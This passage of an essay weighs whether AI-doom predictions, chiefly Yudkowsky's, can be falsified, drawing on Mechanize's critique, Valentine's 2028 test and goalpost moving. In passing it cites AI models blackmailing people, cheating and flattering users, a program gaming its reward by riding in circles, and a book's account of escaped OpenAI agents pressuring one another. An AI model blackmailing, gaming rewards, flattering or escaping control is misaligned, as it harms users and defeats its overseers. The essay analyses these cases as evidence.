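AISafety.info notes that none of the feats people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, from playing chess to making art, was ever widely accepted as one. A supporter of the rival theory can therefore call them all weak signs. On that view, the years before 2026 provide very little evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, even though people dismissed one milestone after another.

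The results and warnings of late 2026 were a harder test of the prediction. But by 5 December the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been public for only 15 days and METR's report for a month, and a consensus could take longer than that to form. Supporters of the rival theory can also protect it from being shown false by calling any milestone weak once people have dismissed it. To be fair to Yudkowsky, they would have to say in advance which milestone they consider strong enough.

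Dismissals also don't show why people dismissed something. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people hide their worry for fear of embarrassment. But if he was also right about adverse selection, many of the sceptics were correct. If people dismissed Deep Blue because it was weak evidence, their reaction fits his prediction but doesn't support his explanation.

### Mechanize's accusation

The founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, have accused Yudkowsky of unfalsifiability more directly than anyone else. They include Ege Erdil, the sceptic about short timelines. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would have alien goals and kill everyone. The book predicts what machines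 will do, whereas Yudkowsky's 2017 essay mostly predicts how people will react, so the accusation could be right about only one of them.

Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory makes no predictions that current AI could contradict. Friendly behaviour doesn't count against it, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever it wants. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everybody, but that is implausible without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers could make them behave well, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both.

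The cookies are a good counterexample to the claim that friendly behaviour is no evidence at all. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because people trust colleagues partly because of long experience with other colleagues, and nobody has experience with a superintelligence.

In the EA Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so the case for them has to rest on logic. The reader also complained that when researchers produce an example in today's models, people dismiss it as a toy. This is a reasonable defence of arguing from theory, but it also supports part of the accusation of unfalsifiability, because a theory whose distinctive predictions are all about very capable systems gets little support from anything that happens before those systems exist.

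Others who share Yudkowsky's worries argue that we can test a theory only against a rival. Their predictions conflicted with those of people who thought AGI was impossible this century, or who expected AI to remain a passive tool. But those predictions don't conflict with the views of someone who expects the same powerful agents and a good outcome, and that person's optimism is just as untested. The argument works if both sides commit to some outcome, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any outcome.

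A prediction also deserves little credit if rivals would have made it too. Another reader argued for this reason that Yudkowsky deserves no special praise for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals people give them. Researchers had described this in 1998. They rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

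Some readers tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. One offered to stake up to $10,000 against AGI arriving soon, but someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or unlimited wealth has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. They therefore discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 immediately and, if neither had happened by the end of 2034, receive double, adjusted for growth in the world's stock markets. They had not settled the terms, and the bet could not have distinguished between Yudkowsky's theory and the view that AGI will come soon and go well anyway, since the sceptic would lose the $1,000 in both cases.

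Participants also discussed whether either side's income had shaped its opinions. Matthew Barnett wrote that he had expressed his doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001, when he realised that alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s, when he concluded that alignment research would not finish in time. He can evidently change his mind, but he became more worried both times, and his critics want to know what would make him less worried.

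Barnett and colleagues' reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is similarly hard to show false. Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating and flattering users as signs of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this is distinctly human. But models learn from human writing, and people have done nearly everything, so it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that Barnett and colleagues would have to call alien.

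The events of summer 2026 did not resolve this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI's escaped agents debating, pressuring one another, choosing leaders and sacrificing themselves. One side can call this behaviour alien because nobody asked for it, while the other can call it human because people do the same. The next case will be informative only if both sides say beforehand what behaviour would count as alien.

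### A test set for January 2028

In mid-2025 Valentine, a member of the LessWrong community, tried to set a test in advance. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asked people who focus on AI doom to stop and reconsider in January 2028 if the situation then "feels basically like it does today". Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, which keeps the decision from depending on the investor's mood that day.

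Valentine accepted that the danger was real but suspected that old emotional pain was driving some of the fear. Talk of AI doom had reminded a friend of a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. On this theory, people in 2028 would say that AGI had taken slightly longer than expected but was now very close.

Valentine could not say exactly what "basically like it does today" meant. A warning might also change what it warned about. If the events in *AI 2027* did not happen, its admirers could say the scenario had alarmed people enough to prevent them. Valentine wanted readers to work out beforehand how they would tell that apart from an ordinary mistake.

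Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied first. He objected that 2028 was too early, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037. Few of them expected anything terrible by 2028, so an uneventful 2028 should not change their minds.

That objection was sound in 2025, but it is weaker now that Lifland and his colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. Their forecast will have failed if January 2028 comes with no such AI and no deliberate slowdown. But several company heads are asking for a slowdown and might get one, which brings back Valentine's worry about warnings that change the outcome.

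Events have also shown that the test is vague. By December 2026 the situation already felt very different from mid-2025, so by Valentine's first wording the test will probably never apply. But Valentine also proposed reconsidering if 2028 brought "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". That could easily be true of a year in which the warnings are louder than ever and everyone is still alive, so the worriers should reconsider under this wording but carry on under the first.

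Even a much more precise test needs someone to apply it. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After the summer's run of AI proofs, the blog's author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found on checking that the answer was less clear, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026*.

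### Moving the goalposts

Goalpost moving means changing what would count as evidence after the evidence has arrived. AI enthusiasts have long accused sceptics of it, complaining that people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it. Yudkowsky's argument about adverse selection partly defended the sceptics against this complaint.

A sceptic can appear to move the goalposts and still be consistent. AI has a 90% chance of having reached the milestone in the first illustration if AGI is near, and a 60% chance if it is not. Failure to reach it therefore favours "not near" by 4 to 1 (40% against 10%), while reaching it favours "near" by only 1.5 to 1 (90% against 60%). The sceptic can fairly argue one year that AGI must be far off because AI can't do this, and the next year that doing it proves little.

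But the sceptic still has to count the milestone as some evidence. Someone who started at 20% should have gone down to about 6% while the milestone was out of reach, and should go up to 27% once AI reaches it. Anyone who used the failure as an argument should make a similar increase after the success. Few people publish such numbers, so outsiders usually can't tell an honest sceptic from one who has changed the standard after the fact. The makers of the Winograd schemas did the next best thing by publicly withdrawing their claim for the test.

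People who expect AGI soon attract the same suspicion when their dates slip. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to *AI 2027*, records that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could outperform the best engineers at AI companies slipped to 2029, while Eli Lifland's moved to about 2032. Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence warrants it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their original text line by line and recorded their misses, rather than moving the goalposts by claiming that the scenario had never really been about 2027. For example, they had imagined the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that the real lead was at most two months. Their dates later moved earlier again, which one would not expect if they were merely postponing their prediction each time it failed to come true.

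Defenders of the 2017 essay can also switch standards, applying the strict reading to proposed counterexamples and the practical reading when they give advice. President Trump's dismissal of the September warnings shows that not everyone agreed. But the advice not to wait for an alarm depends on the claim that a researcher still has to be brave to work on alignment, and his dismissal does not establish that.
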